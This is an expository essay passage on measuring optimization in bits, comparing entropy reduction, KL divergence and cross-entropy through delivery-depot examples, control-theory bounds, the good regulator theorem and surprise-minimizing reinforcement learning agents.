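# Entropy reduction and steering toward preferred outcomes as measures of optimization

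## What does it mean to measure optimization in bits?

Optimization is a basic notion in agent foundations, the study of what goal-directed systems are and how to recognise them. An optimizing process makes a small set of futures likely from many different starting points. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) gives two examples on an imaginary planet. In the first, space probes that land all over the surface roll down the sides of craters and collect at the bottom. In the second, a rocket flies rock samples back to Earth, one very particular place out of all those where the samples could have ended up. The crater is about as simple as such a system gets and the rocket is very complicated, but in both cases someone who didn't know about the crater or the rocket would be unlikely to have predicted the final state.

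Control engineers use a similar idea. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe the usual aim of control as confining a system to as small a set of states as possible when it may start from a wide range of conditions. *Optimization*, a reference page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes optimization as steering the future "into a smaller region of the state-space", the set of all conditions the system could be in. The group acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively.

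"Information" was a loose word until Claude Shannon's theory of communication let engineers measure a telegram and a photograph on the same scale. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, ask whether the same could happen to optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, also wants to use the measure to detect optimizers. The less probable a result would be without an optimizer, the stronger the evidence that there was one. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if any optimizer worth the name would have managed 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, however unlikely it was by chance. Altair's motive is artificial intelligence, where people are building very strong optimization processes with little theory of what such processes are.

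The targets of optimization are such small fractions of the possibilities that the plain fractions are awkward to handle. For example, nobody would get a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times. Yudkowsky therefore takes the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, so each bit stands for one halving of the possibilities. Logarithms also let independent achievements be added. If a process narrows one thing down to one case in eight and an unrelated thing down to one case in four, it has narrowed the combination down to one case in thirty-two, which is 3 bits plus 2 bits, or 5 bits.

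We still have to decide what to count in bits. Yudkowsky's measure starts from a ranking of outcomes, but the simplest candidate needs only their probabilities.

### Eight depots

Suppose a delivery network has eight depots, numbered 1 to 8, and a parcel addressed to depot 1. A faulty sorting machine has left the parcel at one of the eight, each equally likely, and it stays there unless someone moves it. One controller always gets the parcel to depot 1, and another always gets it to depot 5. A sloppy courier gets it to depot 1 with probability 1/2, depot 2 with probability 1/4, depot 3 with probability 1/8, depot 4 with probability 1/16, and each of depots 5 to 8 with probability 1/64.

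The outcome is the depot where the parcel ends up. The *outcome distribution*, p, gives the probabilities of the possible final states given what the process does. For the first controller, it is 1 at depot 1 and 0 everywhere else. The *default distribution*, p0, gives their probabilities if the process were absent, here 1/8 each. A default always depends on what somebody knows. Altair points out that the probes' resting places are no longer surprising once one knows about the crater, so anyone measuring optimization first has to choose which default to compare the result with.

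*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. A state with probability p is worth log2(1/p) bits, one for each halving on the way down from certainty, and the entropy H(p) is the average of that over all the states. Altair, in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, explains it with the children's game Guess Who?, in which a player finds the opponent's hidden card by asking yes-or-no questions. The best question splits the remaining probability in half, and entropy is the average number of questions a good player needs (exactly so when the probabilities halve neatly, as they do here). Eight equally likely depots take three questions:

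H(p0) = 8 × 1/8 × log2(8) = 3 bits

For the courier the best opening question is "Is it depot 1?", which ends the game half the time:

H(p) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 4 × 1/64 × 6 = 2 bits

For a controller that always uses the same depot there is nothing to ask, and the entropy is zero.

*Entropy reduction* is the entropy before the process acts minus the entropy after it acts. The courier reduces entropy by 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and each of the two reliable controllers reduces it by 3 − 0 = 3 bits. In this example, the entropy before the process acts equals the entropy by default, because a parcel that nobody touches stays where it is. The two would differ if a conveyor belt carried every parcel to depot 3 anyway. The entropy would then fall from 3 bits to 0 without a controller, and a fair measure would have to separate the belt's contribution from the controller's.

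Only the parcel's entropy falls, not that of the world as a whole. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* gives two connected reasons. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall, and the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states of the whole system can never merge into one. Many states can appear to funnel into a few only when we look at part of the system. Yudkowsky's example is a switch whose position decides whether the world survives. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch and adds at least that much somewhere else, such as in a photon of waste heat whose state nobody cares about.

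Three more quantities come up constantly in this subject. The first is *KL divergence*, D(p||q), the average under p of log2(p/q). It measures how far p departs from a second distribution q, and it is zero only when the two are equal. For the courier against the default:

D(p||p0) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

This equals the entropy reduction, but only because the default is uniform. Swapping the two distributions changes the answer:

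D(p0||p) = 1/8 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) − 3 = 1.25 bits

If one of the reliable controllers replaces the courier, D(p||p0) is 3 bits, but D(p0||p) is infinite because the default assigns nonzero probability to seven depots that the controller never uses.

*Cross-entropy*, H(p,q), is the average under p of log2(1/q). In terms of the game, it is the number of questions a player needs on average when the outcomes follow p but the player has planned the questions for q. Somebody who expects the courier's pattern, and meets parcels that nobody has touched, asks too many:

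H(p0,p) = 34/8 = 4.25 bits

The cross-entropy is 4.25 bits, the sum of 3 bits of entropy and 1.25 bits of divergence. For any pair of distributions p and q, H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p||q).

*Mutual information* concerns two variables at once. Let X be the depot where the parcel starts and A the action the controller takes. Then I(X;A) is the number of bits by which learning the action reduces one's uncertainty about the start. If a controller checks only whether the parcel is in depots 1 to 4 or depots 5 to 8, and does one thing in the first case and another in the second, then anyone who watches the action is left with four candidate depots out of eight:

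I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

### What a controller has to know

Mutual information matters here because of a theorem that ties it to entropy reduction. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, stated it as a general limit on control, building on a result that Lloyd had published in 1989, and their 2004 paper gives a new proof. It is the best-known link between control and information in agent foundations, though control theory at large has others. Let Y be the state after the action, and write ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) for the entropy reduction. Then

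ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;A)

A policy can reduce entropy by at most the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve, plus the number of bits of mutual information between its own action and the initial state. A *blind* policy is one whose action is independent of the initial state, so that I(X;A) = 0. Its action may be fixed or random, though Touchette and Lloyd prove that some fixed action always does at least as well as any random mixture. A *sighted* policy is one whose action depends on the initial state. Control theorists call blind policies open-loop and sighted policies closed-loop.

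Headphones make the difference familiar. Foam earplugs are blind: they muffle whatever arrives, and nothing about them varies with the sound outside. Noise-cancelling headphones have a microphone, and they produce an inverted copy of the incoming wave that cancels it. The signal they emit therefore shares a great deal of information with the noise, and this is how they can remove sound that the padding lets through. Switched off, they are earplugs again. In the theorem's terms the outside noise is X, what reaches the ear is Y, and the signal from the headphones is A. (The analogy is a loose one, since quiet and low entropy are different things, and a steady blare is low in entropy too.)

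Suppose the depots lie on a ring road and the controller can only send the parcel a fixed number of stops clockwise, from none to seven. The best blind reduction is then zero. Sending every parcel three stops on, for example, only renumbers the depots and leaves the entropy at 3 bits. To get every parcel to depot 1, the controller must send it a different number of stops from each starting depot. The action then identifies the starting depot, so I(X;A) is 3 bits, and the entropy falls by 3 bits, the most the bound allows. The controller that checks only which half of the ring the parcel is in can leave parcels in depots 1 to 4 alone and send the others four stops on. This halves the number of possible depots, so one bit of information about the start yields one bit of entropy reduction.

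If the controller now has a van that collects the parcel from wherever it is and drives it to depot 1, it needs no information to achieve the same 3-bit reduction, since the instruction "send the van" is the same every time. The best blind reduction has risen from zero to 3 bits. Somebody in the van still has to find the parcel, but the theorem counts only information that passes through the controller's action. The amount of information required therefore depends on where one draws the line between the controller and its surroundings.

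The blind term is the largest reduction a blind policy could achieve from *any* starting distribution, and the actual one may be far less favourable. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, shows why the term must be defined this way with a guessing game on strings of five binary digits. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random other string. If the string is moderately uncertain at the start, a policy that can read it reduces the entropy to zero, while a blind policy usually guesses wrong and increases the entropy, so its best "reduction" is negative. Adding that negative number to the mutual information would give a total smaller than the sighted policy's reduction, and the inequality would be false. With the maximum taken over all starting distributions, the blind term is zero and the inequality holds.

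Researchers in agent foundations like to apply the theorem in reverse. If entropy falls by more than any blind policy could manage, they can conclude, without examining the policy's internals, that it is using information about its surroundings. It is harder to tell how much information it uses, because the bound is often loose. In a version of the game where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, the best blind reduction is 1 bit. For this version, *Proof Explained* considers a policy that reads the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last. From a uniform start, the policy reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, which proves that it uses at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually uses 4. Starting it only on strings that end in 1 gives a better estimate of at least 3 bits, but an observer would have to know to try that.

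Information also does not guarantee a reduction in entropy. A controller on the ring road could move parcels from odd-numbered depots one stop forward and those from even-numbered depots one stop back. It needs one bit of information to do this, whether the depot's number is odd or even, but the parcel's location remains as uncertain as before.

Real controllers vary in how close they come to the limit. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a standard method for controlling chaos on the logistic map, a one-line equation whose values change unpredictably, using about ten thousand trajectories for each measurement. The method came close to the theoretical optimum when the sensor reported the position only to the nearest grid cell, but fell well short when the sensor added random noise, because the controller then sometimes applied different corrections to the same true position.

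The theorem caps the entropy reduction that one action can achieve. The later *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) computes the reduction itself, over one step or several. For systems that need continuous control, the relevant quantity is the rate at which the controller receives information. Control engineers have long used the Data Rate Theorem, which covers unstable linear systems without noise and requires information to arrive faster than deviations grow along the system's unstable directions. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that also covers noisy and nonlinear systems. The controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the control were switched off. For example, if a single bit flips at random at a rate of once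 per second, keeping it at 0 for 70 percent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second. The bound is most useful when the aim is to hold a system tightly in place. When the aim is to spread the system more widely than it would spread by itself, the bound can be negative, and in the case the paper works out, the best control needs no information.

All these results treat a narrow final distribution as the controller's goal. Touchette and Lloyd wrote from the start that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", though the ability to limit entropy is a prerequisite. In an example from their 2004 paper, a controller is meant to set a bit to 0. It reads the bit through a sensor that is sometimes wrong, and flips the bit if the sensor reports a 1. By their standard of efficiency, the controller is perfect when the sensor is always right, but also when the sensor is always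 wrong and the bit always ends at 1. Similarly, the two reliable controllers in the depot example score 3 bits each, although only one gets the parcel to its address. These cases raise the question of whether entropy reduction measures optimization or only concentration.

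## Why does entropy reduction not register direction?

The formula for entropy contains the probabilities of the states and nothing else about them, so renaming the states leaves it unchanged. To prove this, let π be a rule that gives every state x a new name π(x), with no two states getting the same name. The renamed states have a distribution q with q(π(x)) = p(x) for every x, and therefore

H(q) = Σ q(y) × log2(1/q(y)) = Σ p(x) × log2(1/p(x)) = H(p)

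because both sums contain the same terms in a different order.

Swapping the names of depots 1 and 5 turns the controller that always delivers to the parcel's address into the one that always delivers to depot 5. Entropy doesn't depend on the names, so both controllers score 3 bits. They would also tie under any other formula whose only inputs were entropies, such as the square of the reduction or the reduction divided by the starting entropy, because the inputs would be the same for both.

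Unreliable controllers also get the same score whichever outcomes they favor. There are 1,680 ways to assign the sloppy courier's probabilities to the eight depots, and each reduces entropy by 1 bit. In half of them, the parcel has only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching depot 1.

Control theorists already know about this invariance, which Touchette (2000) lists among the basic properties of entropy in *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*. It is weaker for a continuous quantity such as temperature, because stretching the scale changes the entropy, but shifting every value by a constant does not. By this measure, a thermostat that holds a room within half a degree of 35°C therefore does as well as one that holds it within half a degree of 20°C.

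The guessing game on strings of five binary digits has the same symmetry. In the version where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, a policy that reads none of the digits can lower the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94 at best. Reading one digit before guessing lowers it to 4.85 bits, reading two to 4.64, and reading all five to zero. The same policies give the same figures if a correct guess produces 10110 instead of 00000, even if 00000 opens a safe and 10110 sets off the alarm. Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't change either, because the best blind reduction and the mutual information are the same in both games.

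### Steering without reducing entropy

A large reduction in entropy, then, does not show that a process has steered toward a goal, which means making preferred outcomes more likely than they would be by default. A process can also steer without reducing entropy. Suppose the parcel is certainly in depot 5 and a van takes it to depot 1, the correct destination. The chance of a correct delivery rises from 0 to 1, but the entropy stays at 0 bits.

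Steering can even raise entropy. Suppose the parcel in depot 5 is a load of road salt that any of depots 1 to 4 could use, and the dispatcher sends it to one of the four at random so that none of them always goes first. Every delivery meets the goal, but the entropy rises from 0 to log2(4) = 2 bits, so the entropy reduction is −2 bits. A thief who always returned the salt to depot 5 from whichever of the four had received it would undo the delivery and score +2 bits.

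In poker, acting randomly can be the best strategy. Suppose a player has a hand that beats only a bluff and faces a bet as large as the pot. If the player always folds, the opponent can bluff every time and take the pot. If the player always calls, the opponent can stop bluffing and bet only with strong hands. The player can avoid both problems by calling exactly half the time, because a bluff then wins the pot as often as it loses an equal bet and earns nothing on average. If we treat the player's action as the outcome, its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Always folding or always calling would reduce that entropy to zero and lose money. In a real game, the best mix can include more than two actions. With a pair of nines against an aggressive re-raise, for example, it may be best to sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold.

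### What the control theorists claimed

The people who introduced entropy into control theory saw a narrow distribution as a means to other goals. Touchette starts from two more familiar quantities: the distance between the average final state and the target, and the average error of the individual final states. Stability requires a small error, and Touchette then uses entropy to measure how uncertain the final state is. This step drops the target, because error is measured from a particular point, while entropy stays the same if the whole distribution is moved elsewhere.

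The same thesis adapts an example from Norbert Wiener in which trains arrive at a junction on track 1 or track 2, and a signalman's lever connects one of these to the only track out. A train on the unconnected track crashes. A signalman who learns which track the train is on has received one bit of information and can set the lever correctly. Touchette counts this as removing one bit of uncertainty about whether the train ends up "on track or crashed", and holds that the meaning of the information plays no role in a control system's performance. But a saboteur with the same bit could set the lever wrongly every time. All the trains would crash, and the entropy reduction would again be one bit because the outcome would be just as certain.

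Touchette and Lloyd justify the choice of entropy by what it takes to stabilize a system. Holding a system near an operating point requires the ability to lower its entropy or to shield it from noise and other sources of entropy, so they call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. The example of the van that moves a parcel from depot 5 to depot 1 is consistent with this, because the starting point is certain and nothing disturbs the journey.

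Touchette and Lloyd treat direction separately, under the heading of controllability. A system is perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible final state, some action leads there with certainty. On the ring road from the previous section, for example, some number of stops leads from any depot to any other. If the controller can also observe the starting state exactly, it can bring the system to any final state its designer chooses, and on the ring road each choice of depot takes the same 3 bits of information. Someone who studies such a system loses little by leaving the target out of the calculation. In their closing remarks, they say that entropy was one choice of measure. Other applications might call for minimizing the distance to a target point, the energy used, or the KL divergence from a target distribution, and if the aim is to mix or destabilize a system, the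 controller should raise its entropy.

There is also a practical reason to worry about scatter before direction, which is that a consistent error can be easier to fix. If a controller always delivers to depot 5 instead of depot 1, sending every parcel four stops further round the ring corrects the error without any information about individual parcels, whereas gathering scattered parcels at depot 1 requires information about each one. Redirecting parcels this way works only if people know the right destination and have a route to it. Some outcomes, such as a train crash, can't be reversed by changing a setting afterward.

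Sometimes it doesn't matter that entropy reduction fails to register direction, because any stable state will do. A programmer who clears a block of memory before using it can fill it with zeros or with ones, as long as the program is written to expect that value. Two hikers who have lost each other need to end up in the same place, and it hardly matters where.

### The good regulator theorem

The same substitution of entropy for a goal underlies a theorem of cybernetics. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) begins with the set Z of all possible outcomes and a subset G of good ones. When a hunter fires at a passing pheasant, G is the set of outcomes in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if the outcome falls in G whatever the wind, the light and the bird's angle of flight.

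Conant and Ashby then mention two other criteria for outcomes on a numerical scale, a small root-mean-square value and a small entropy, H(Z). They adopt entropy because it still applies when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, like the species of fish in a trawl. They define successful regulation as minimal H(Z), and G plays no part in the theorem. In their view the two criteria tend to agree, because a perfectly constant outcome makes both zero. But a constant outcome has a root-mean-square of zero only if its value is the zero of the scale. If a hunter always shoots exactly two metres behind the bird, the outcome has zero entropy but a root-mean-square error of two metres.

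The theorem proves that the simplest regulator with minimal H(Z) responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. Suppose a regulator with minimal H(Z) sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes. We could then shift a little probability from whichever outcome is less likely overall to the other. This would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so H(Z) was not minimal. All of the regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator uses only one of them. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, which is the sense in which Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

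In this argument, probability moves toward the likelier outcome, whether or not that outcome is in G. Conant and Ashby noticed that very different distributions of outcomes can share the same minimal entropy, but they set the possibility aside because it would only complicate the proof. This doesn't affect the theorem, since the argument works for each such distribution separately, but it matters to anyone who cares which outcome occurs. On the ring road, eight distributions have minimal entropy, one for each depot, and seven of them are failures.

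A critic in the discussion of *fixing the good regulator theorem* gives a case where the entropy criterion actively favours the bad outcome. A city's streets tend to fill with garbage. The regulator can fight this with partial success, or it can do nothing and be sure of filthy streets. To put numbers on it, suppose that sweeping leaves the streets clean with probability 0.8. The entropy is then 0.72 bits if the regulator sweeps and zero if it does not, so the "good regulator" is the one that never picks up a broom. (Entropy can fall with no regulator at all, as when friction brings a pendulum to rest.)

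Another participant defends the original paper by arguing that "good" means good at keeping outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed this was the same as maximizing utility. This is a correct reading of their definition, but they motivate the theorem with air traffic control and a brain that keeps its owner alive, and both require more than regular outcomes. A further reply suggests restoring the goal by minimizing the entropy of a variable built for the purpose, though the goal would then be implicit in the choice of variable.

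The theorem has drawn other criticism. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the original paper has over 1,700 citations and reports a debate about whether it proves what its title asserts. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point to many artificial systems that perform tasks with no apparent internal model, which suggests to them that the result does not easily extend beyond its restricted setting. The researcher John Wentworth's version, as *a generalization of the good regulator theorem* describes it, keeps the idea but has the regulator maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy.

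### Agents that seek only predictability

If low entropy has no direction, an agent that pursues it and nothing else should not look as though it has a sensible goal. One experiment seemed to show the opposite. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", and the reward for reaching a state s was

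r(s) = log p_θ(s)

where p_θ is a simple statistical model of the states that the agent has already visited in the current episode. Familiar states earn more than surprising ones. The average of −r is the cross-entropy between the states the agent visits and the model, and since cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, an agent that collects a high reward must be keeping the entropy of its states low.

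One test used a small version of Tetris, with a board four squares wide and ten high and pieces made of three squares. The model recorded how often each square had been full. After 3,000 rounds of training, averaged over six runs, the agents played almost perfectly and never lost, matching agents trained directly to avoid losing. Two methods that reward novelty got steadily worse because they built increasingly varied heaps of blocks. In a first-person shooting game, the surprise-minimizing agents learned to dodge fireballs. In tests with a simulated humanoid, averaged over twelve runs, they learned to brace themselves at a cliff edge and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at them.

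The reward had no term for clearing rows, avoiding fireballs or staying upright. Much of the apparent goal came instead from the choice of environments. Berseth and colleagues picked ones in which disorder grows unless somebody acts against it. To measure the room for improvement, they estimated entropy under random play and under their method. It fell from 17.1 to 5.2 in Tetris but only from 180.0 to 177.1 in the Atari game *Berzerk*, and it rose from 269.1 to 274.9 in *River Raid*. They expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. It does well at Tetris because an almost empty board is both highly predictable and what a good player wants.

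Even in Tetris, an agent can keep entropy low without playing well. According to an appendix to the paper, agents tended to stack the pieces into a single tower, because losing quickly also keeps entropy low. In the shooting game, they got themselves killed as soon as possible to return to the familiar starting position. The researchers prevented this by fixing the length of the episodes and changing the rules. They made the player in the shooting game invulnerable during training, and in Tetris they cleared the board after a loss but let the episode continue. After these changes, the easiest way to keep entropy low was to play well. Not every result depended on such changes. When the researchers removed early endings from the humanoid tasks, the agents still learned to fall less often from the cliff and the pedestal, presumably because a falling body passes through many unusual positions.

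Another demonstration resembles the relabelling argument. Before an episode, Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's record of past states with images of a Tetris board they had chosen. Under the same reward formula, the agent built a box when the images showed a box and a checkerboard when they showed a checkerboard. The paper presents this as a simple form of imitation, but it also shows that the formula favours neither pattern until someone supplies one. The agent then works toward a target distribution as well as toward low entropy. Berseth and colleagues add that the choice of what the agent observes strongly influences its behaviour, so a designer could also set tasks that way.

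Later work used predictability to supplement a goal. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the method to managing energy use. The agent's main reward came from the energy task, and a reward for low surprise was added with a weight of about 0.12. The added reward made energy use steadier during the simulation, but the energy reward still determined what the agent was trying to achieve.

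*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and drops the fixed preference for low entropy. It demonstrates the problem in two environments, a maze and a field of butterflies to catch. An agent that maximized entropy found its way through the maze but caught no butterflies, and minimizing entropy was not reliable across both environments either. The paper therefore introduces an agent that learns whether to maximize or minimize entropy. In these experiments, interesting behaviour was associated with a large difference between an agent's final entropy and that of an agent acting at random, whether higher or lower.

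## Does comparing outcomes with a target distribution fix it?

The surprise-minimizing agents built a box or a checkerboard only after somebody had shown them pictures of one. We can give a measure of optimization its direction in the same way, by choosing a *target distribution*, q, that gives high probability to the outcomes somebody wants and low probability to the rest. We then compare the outcome distribution, p, with q.

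People more often express what they want as utilities than as probabilities. A *utility function*, u, assigns a number to each outcome so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average number. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. A recipient who assigns a utility of 10 to depot 1 and 0 to every other depot has the same preferences as one who assigns 25 and 5.

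### From utilities to code lengths

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses codes to connect utilities with probabilities. An efficient code gives short labels to common things and long labels to rare ones, as Morse code does with one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The ideal label for a state of probability q is log2(1/q) bits long. Wentworth's example of optimization is building a house, with the plot described in a code designed for plots that probably have a house on them. A finished house gets a short label and a pile of lumber gets a long one, so the builders shorten the plot's description as they work. Wentworth deliberately chooses a code that fits the plot badly at the start, because it describes the world the builders are trying to bring about.

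If outcomes follow p and the code was designed for q, the average label is H(p,q) bits long. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel restate Wentworth's construction in base 2 in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They turn any utility function on a finite set of outcomes into a target:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's target probability and so takes one bit off its label. Taking logarithms gives u(x) = log2(Z) − log2(1/q(x)), and averaging both sides over p gives

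E[u] = log2(Z) − H(p,q) = log2(Z) − H(p) − D(p||q)

Z depends on the utilities but not on what the process does, so raising expected utility by one unit lowers the cross-entropy by one bit. The process with the highest expected utility is therefore the one with the smallest cross-entropy, H(p) + D(p||q).

Entropy reduction accounts for only the first of those terms. Suppose the target for the parcel addressed to depot 1 is 1/2 on depot 1 and 1/14 on each of the other seven. This corresponds to a utility of log2(7), or 2.81, for depot 1 and zero for the others, so Z is 14 and log2(Z) is 3.81. Both reliable controllers have an entropy of zero, so their expected utilities differ only because of the divergence, D(p||q). The divergence is 1 bit for the controller that always delivers to depot 1 and 3.81 bits for the one that always delivers to depot 5, which gives expected utilities of 2.81 and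 0. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that only the entropy term matters if a process can produce any distribution, because the best choice is then to make one state certain. Wentworth replied that the divergence term determines which state that is.

Ortega and Braun had made the conversion earlier, starting from probabilities. Their paper *A conversion between utility and information* asks which numbers could serve as rewards if they must meet three conditions. Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up, so that the reward for coffee and a croissant equals the reward for the coffee plus the reward for a croissant given that one has had the coffee. And more probable events must have higher rewards. Because the probabilities of successive events multiply while their rewards add, only a logarithm will do:

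r(x) = k × log P(x)

where the positive constant k merely sets the unit.

Ortega and Braun use the system's own probabilities, treating a history as desirable for a system to the extent that the system tends to produce it. A system's expected reward is then minus its entropy. In the earlier equation, q equals p, so the divergence is zero and only H(p) is left. We therefore get entropy reduction as the measure if we assume that a process's goal is whatever it usually does, which is why always delivering to depot 5 got the highest possible score.

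A divergence appears when the environment does not behave as the system predicts. In one of Ortega and Braun's simulations, a program predicts the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. As the program learns the coin's bias, the divergence between the real and predicted frequencies shrinks to zero. The cross-entropy settles at the coin's entropy, about 0.47 bits a toss, which learning cannot reduce.

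The conversion has a problem when utility has no upper limit. One of Wentworth's readers imagined a pigeon keeper who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible. Each additional hole must shorten the wall's label, but no label can be shorter than zero, so eventually no shorter label is available. Wentworth's solution is to cap the number of holes, work out the label lengths, and then let the cap grow. Every label becomes infinitely long, but the difference in length between any two labels approaches a finite number of bits. Outcomes can still be compared, though the length of a single label no longer means anything.

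### Divergence on its own

Dropping the entropy term and scoring a process by D(p||q) alone can give absurd results for a single goal, even though this score is zero exactly when the outcomes follow the target. The table shows the scores in bits (lower is better), first for the target above and then for the target we get by doubling every utility, which puts probability 7/8 on depot 1 and 1/56 on each of the others.

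| What happens to the parcel | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | KL divergence, utilities doubled | Cross-entropy, utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves it | 0.46 | 3.46 | 2.11 | 5.11 |
| The sloppy courier takes it | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| It always goes to depot 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| It always goes to depot 5 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 5.81 | 5.81 |

With the original utilities, perfect delivery has a higher, and therefore worse, KL divergence than doing nothing, and the sloppy courier has the lowest. A controller would have to misdeliver half the parcels and spread them evenly over the wrong depots to reach zero. Cross-entropy ranks the four correctly.

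Rearranging the earlier equation shows where the trouble comes from:

D(p||q) = log2(Z) − E[u] − H(p)

A process can lower its KL divergence from the target by raising expected utility or entropy, and each bit of either lowers it by one bit. Perfect delivery raises expected utility by 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits compared with leaving the parcel alone, but it removes 3 bits of entropy, so its divergence is 0.54 bits higher. Used alone, KL divergence therefore penalizes the concentration of outcomes that entropy reduction counts as optimization.

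Doubling the utilities doesn't change what the recipient wants, but it raises the gain in expected utility to 4.91, which outweighs the 3 bits. Perfect delivery now has a divergence of 0.19 bits, against 2.11 for doing nothing. Perfect delivery scores better when the utility of depot 1 exceeds that of the others by more than 24/7, or about 3.43, and whether it does depends only on the choice of unit. Under cross-entropy, doubling the utilities doubles the gaps between the scores but keeps their order.

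KL divergence gives the right order when no process can change the entropy. Wentworth shows how to arrange this by describing more of the world. Suppose someone can set a variable by either flipping a coin or rolling a die, and the two methods would give the variable different entropies. We can instead have both the coin and the die thrown every time, include both results in the description, and let the person choose only which result to copy. The total entropy is then the same whichever they choose.

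We could add a logbook that records where each parcel started. If nobody moves the parcel, its location is uncertain but always matches the logbook entry, so the entropy of the two together is 3 bits. If the parcel always goes to depot 1, its location is certain but the logbook entry is not, and the total is again 3 bits. If the target distribution assigns equal probability to every logbook entry, the KL divergences for doing nothing, perfect delivery and delivery to depot 5 become 3.46, 1 and 3.81, the same as the cross-entropies. The original KL scores were wrong because they counted the uncertainty that delivery removed from the parcel's location but omitted the record of its starting depot that remained elsewhere. An observer who sees only the final depot can use cross-entropy instead.

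### Which way round?

Swapping p and q in the divergence changes what it penalizes. Suppose any of depots 1 to 4 can use the load of road salt, and the target distribution assigns 1/4 to each of those four depots and zero to the others. A haulier offers only two services, one that takes every load to depot 1 and one that spreads loads evenly over all eight depots.

- By D(p||q), the depot 1 service scores log2(4) = 2 bits and the even spread is infinitely bad, because it sends salt to depots where the target allows none.
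- By D(q||p), the even spread scores log2(2) = 1 bit and the depot 1 service is infinitely bad, because it never reaches three of the depots that the target includes.

D(p||q) is an average weighted by p, the distribution of the process's outcomes. It is infinite if the process can reach a state that has zero probability under q, the target distribution, while states that the process never reaches add nothing to it directly. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this direction may not penalize a distribution enough for missing some of the target's peaks. D(q||p) is weighted by q instead, and it is infinite if p gives zero probability to a state that has positive probability under q. Statisticians call the effect of minimizing D(p||q) "zero forcing" and that of minimizing D(q||p) "zero avoiding", according to *An Introduction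 to Variational Inference* (2021).

If all four depots must have salt before winter, D(q||p) is the better choice, since it rules out leaving any of them empty. If salt at any one of them would do, D(p||q) is better, though it still assigns a 2-bit penalty to sending all the salt to one depot, which does no harm in that case. Cross-entropy H(p,q) is 2 bits for the depot 1 service and for any other way of dividing the salt among the four depots, including the dispatcher's even-handed lottery. Unlike KL divergence, it therefore suits someone who doesn't care how the salt is divided.

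For the parcel with a single address, D(q||p) fails if the target gives the wrong depots even a little probability. It is then infinite whether the parcel always goes to depot 1 or always goes to depot 5, because each policy gives the other seven depots zero probability. The cross-entropy with its arguments swapped, H(q,p), fails in the same way, since it equals H(q) + D(q||p) and H(q) is fixed. Only H(p,q) matches expected utility.

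The situation reverses if the target puts all its probability on depot 1. D(p||q) is then infinite for every process that ever misses. D(q||p) becomes log2(1/p(1)), where p(1) is the chance of a correct delivery, and its values are sensible: 0 bits for perfect delivery, 1 for the courier, 3 for doing nothing, and infinity for always delivering to depot 5.

The choice of direction matters most when the process can't reproduce the target, as with the haulier's two services. If it can, both divergences reach zero at p = q. A small value of either one also guarantees a close match. By Pinsker's inequality, if either divergence is below δ (measured with natural logarithms), no outcome's probability differs from its target by more than the square root of δ/2. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for training diffusion models to give varied outputs, uses this bound to argue for D(q||p) and presents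 it as a guarantee of diversity that ordinary reward maximization cannot offer. The same bound holds for D(p||q).

### What sets the scale?

Although cross-entropy gets the order right, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel object that it is not a useful measure of optimization in bits. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the measured optimization. In the table, perfect delivery beats doing nothing by 2.46 bits in one column and 4.91 in another, even though the controller does the same thing in both.

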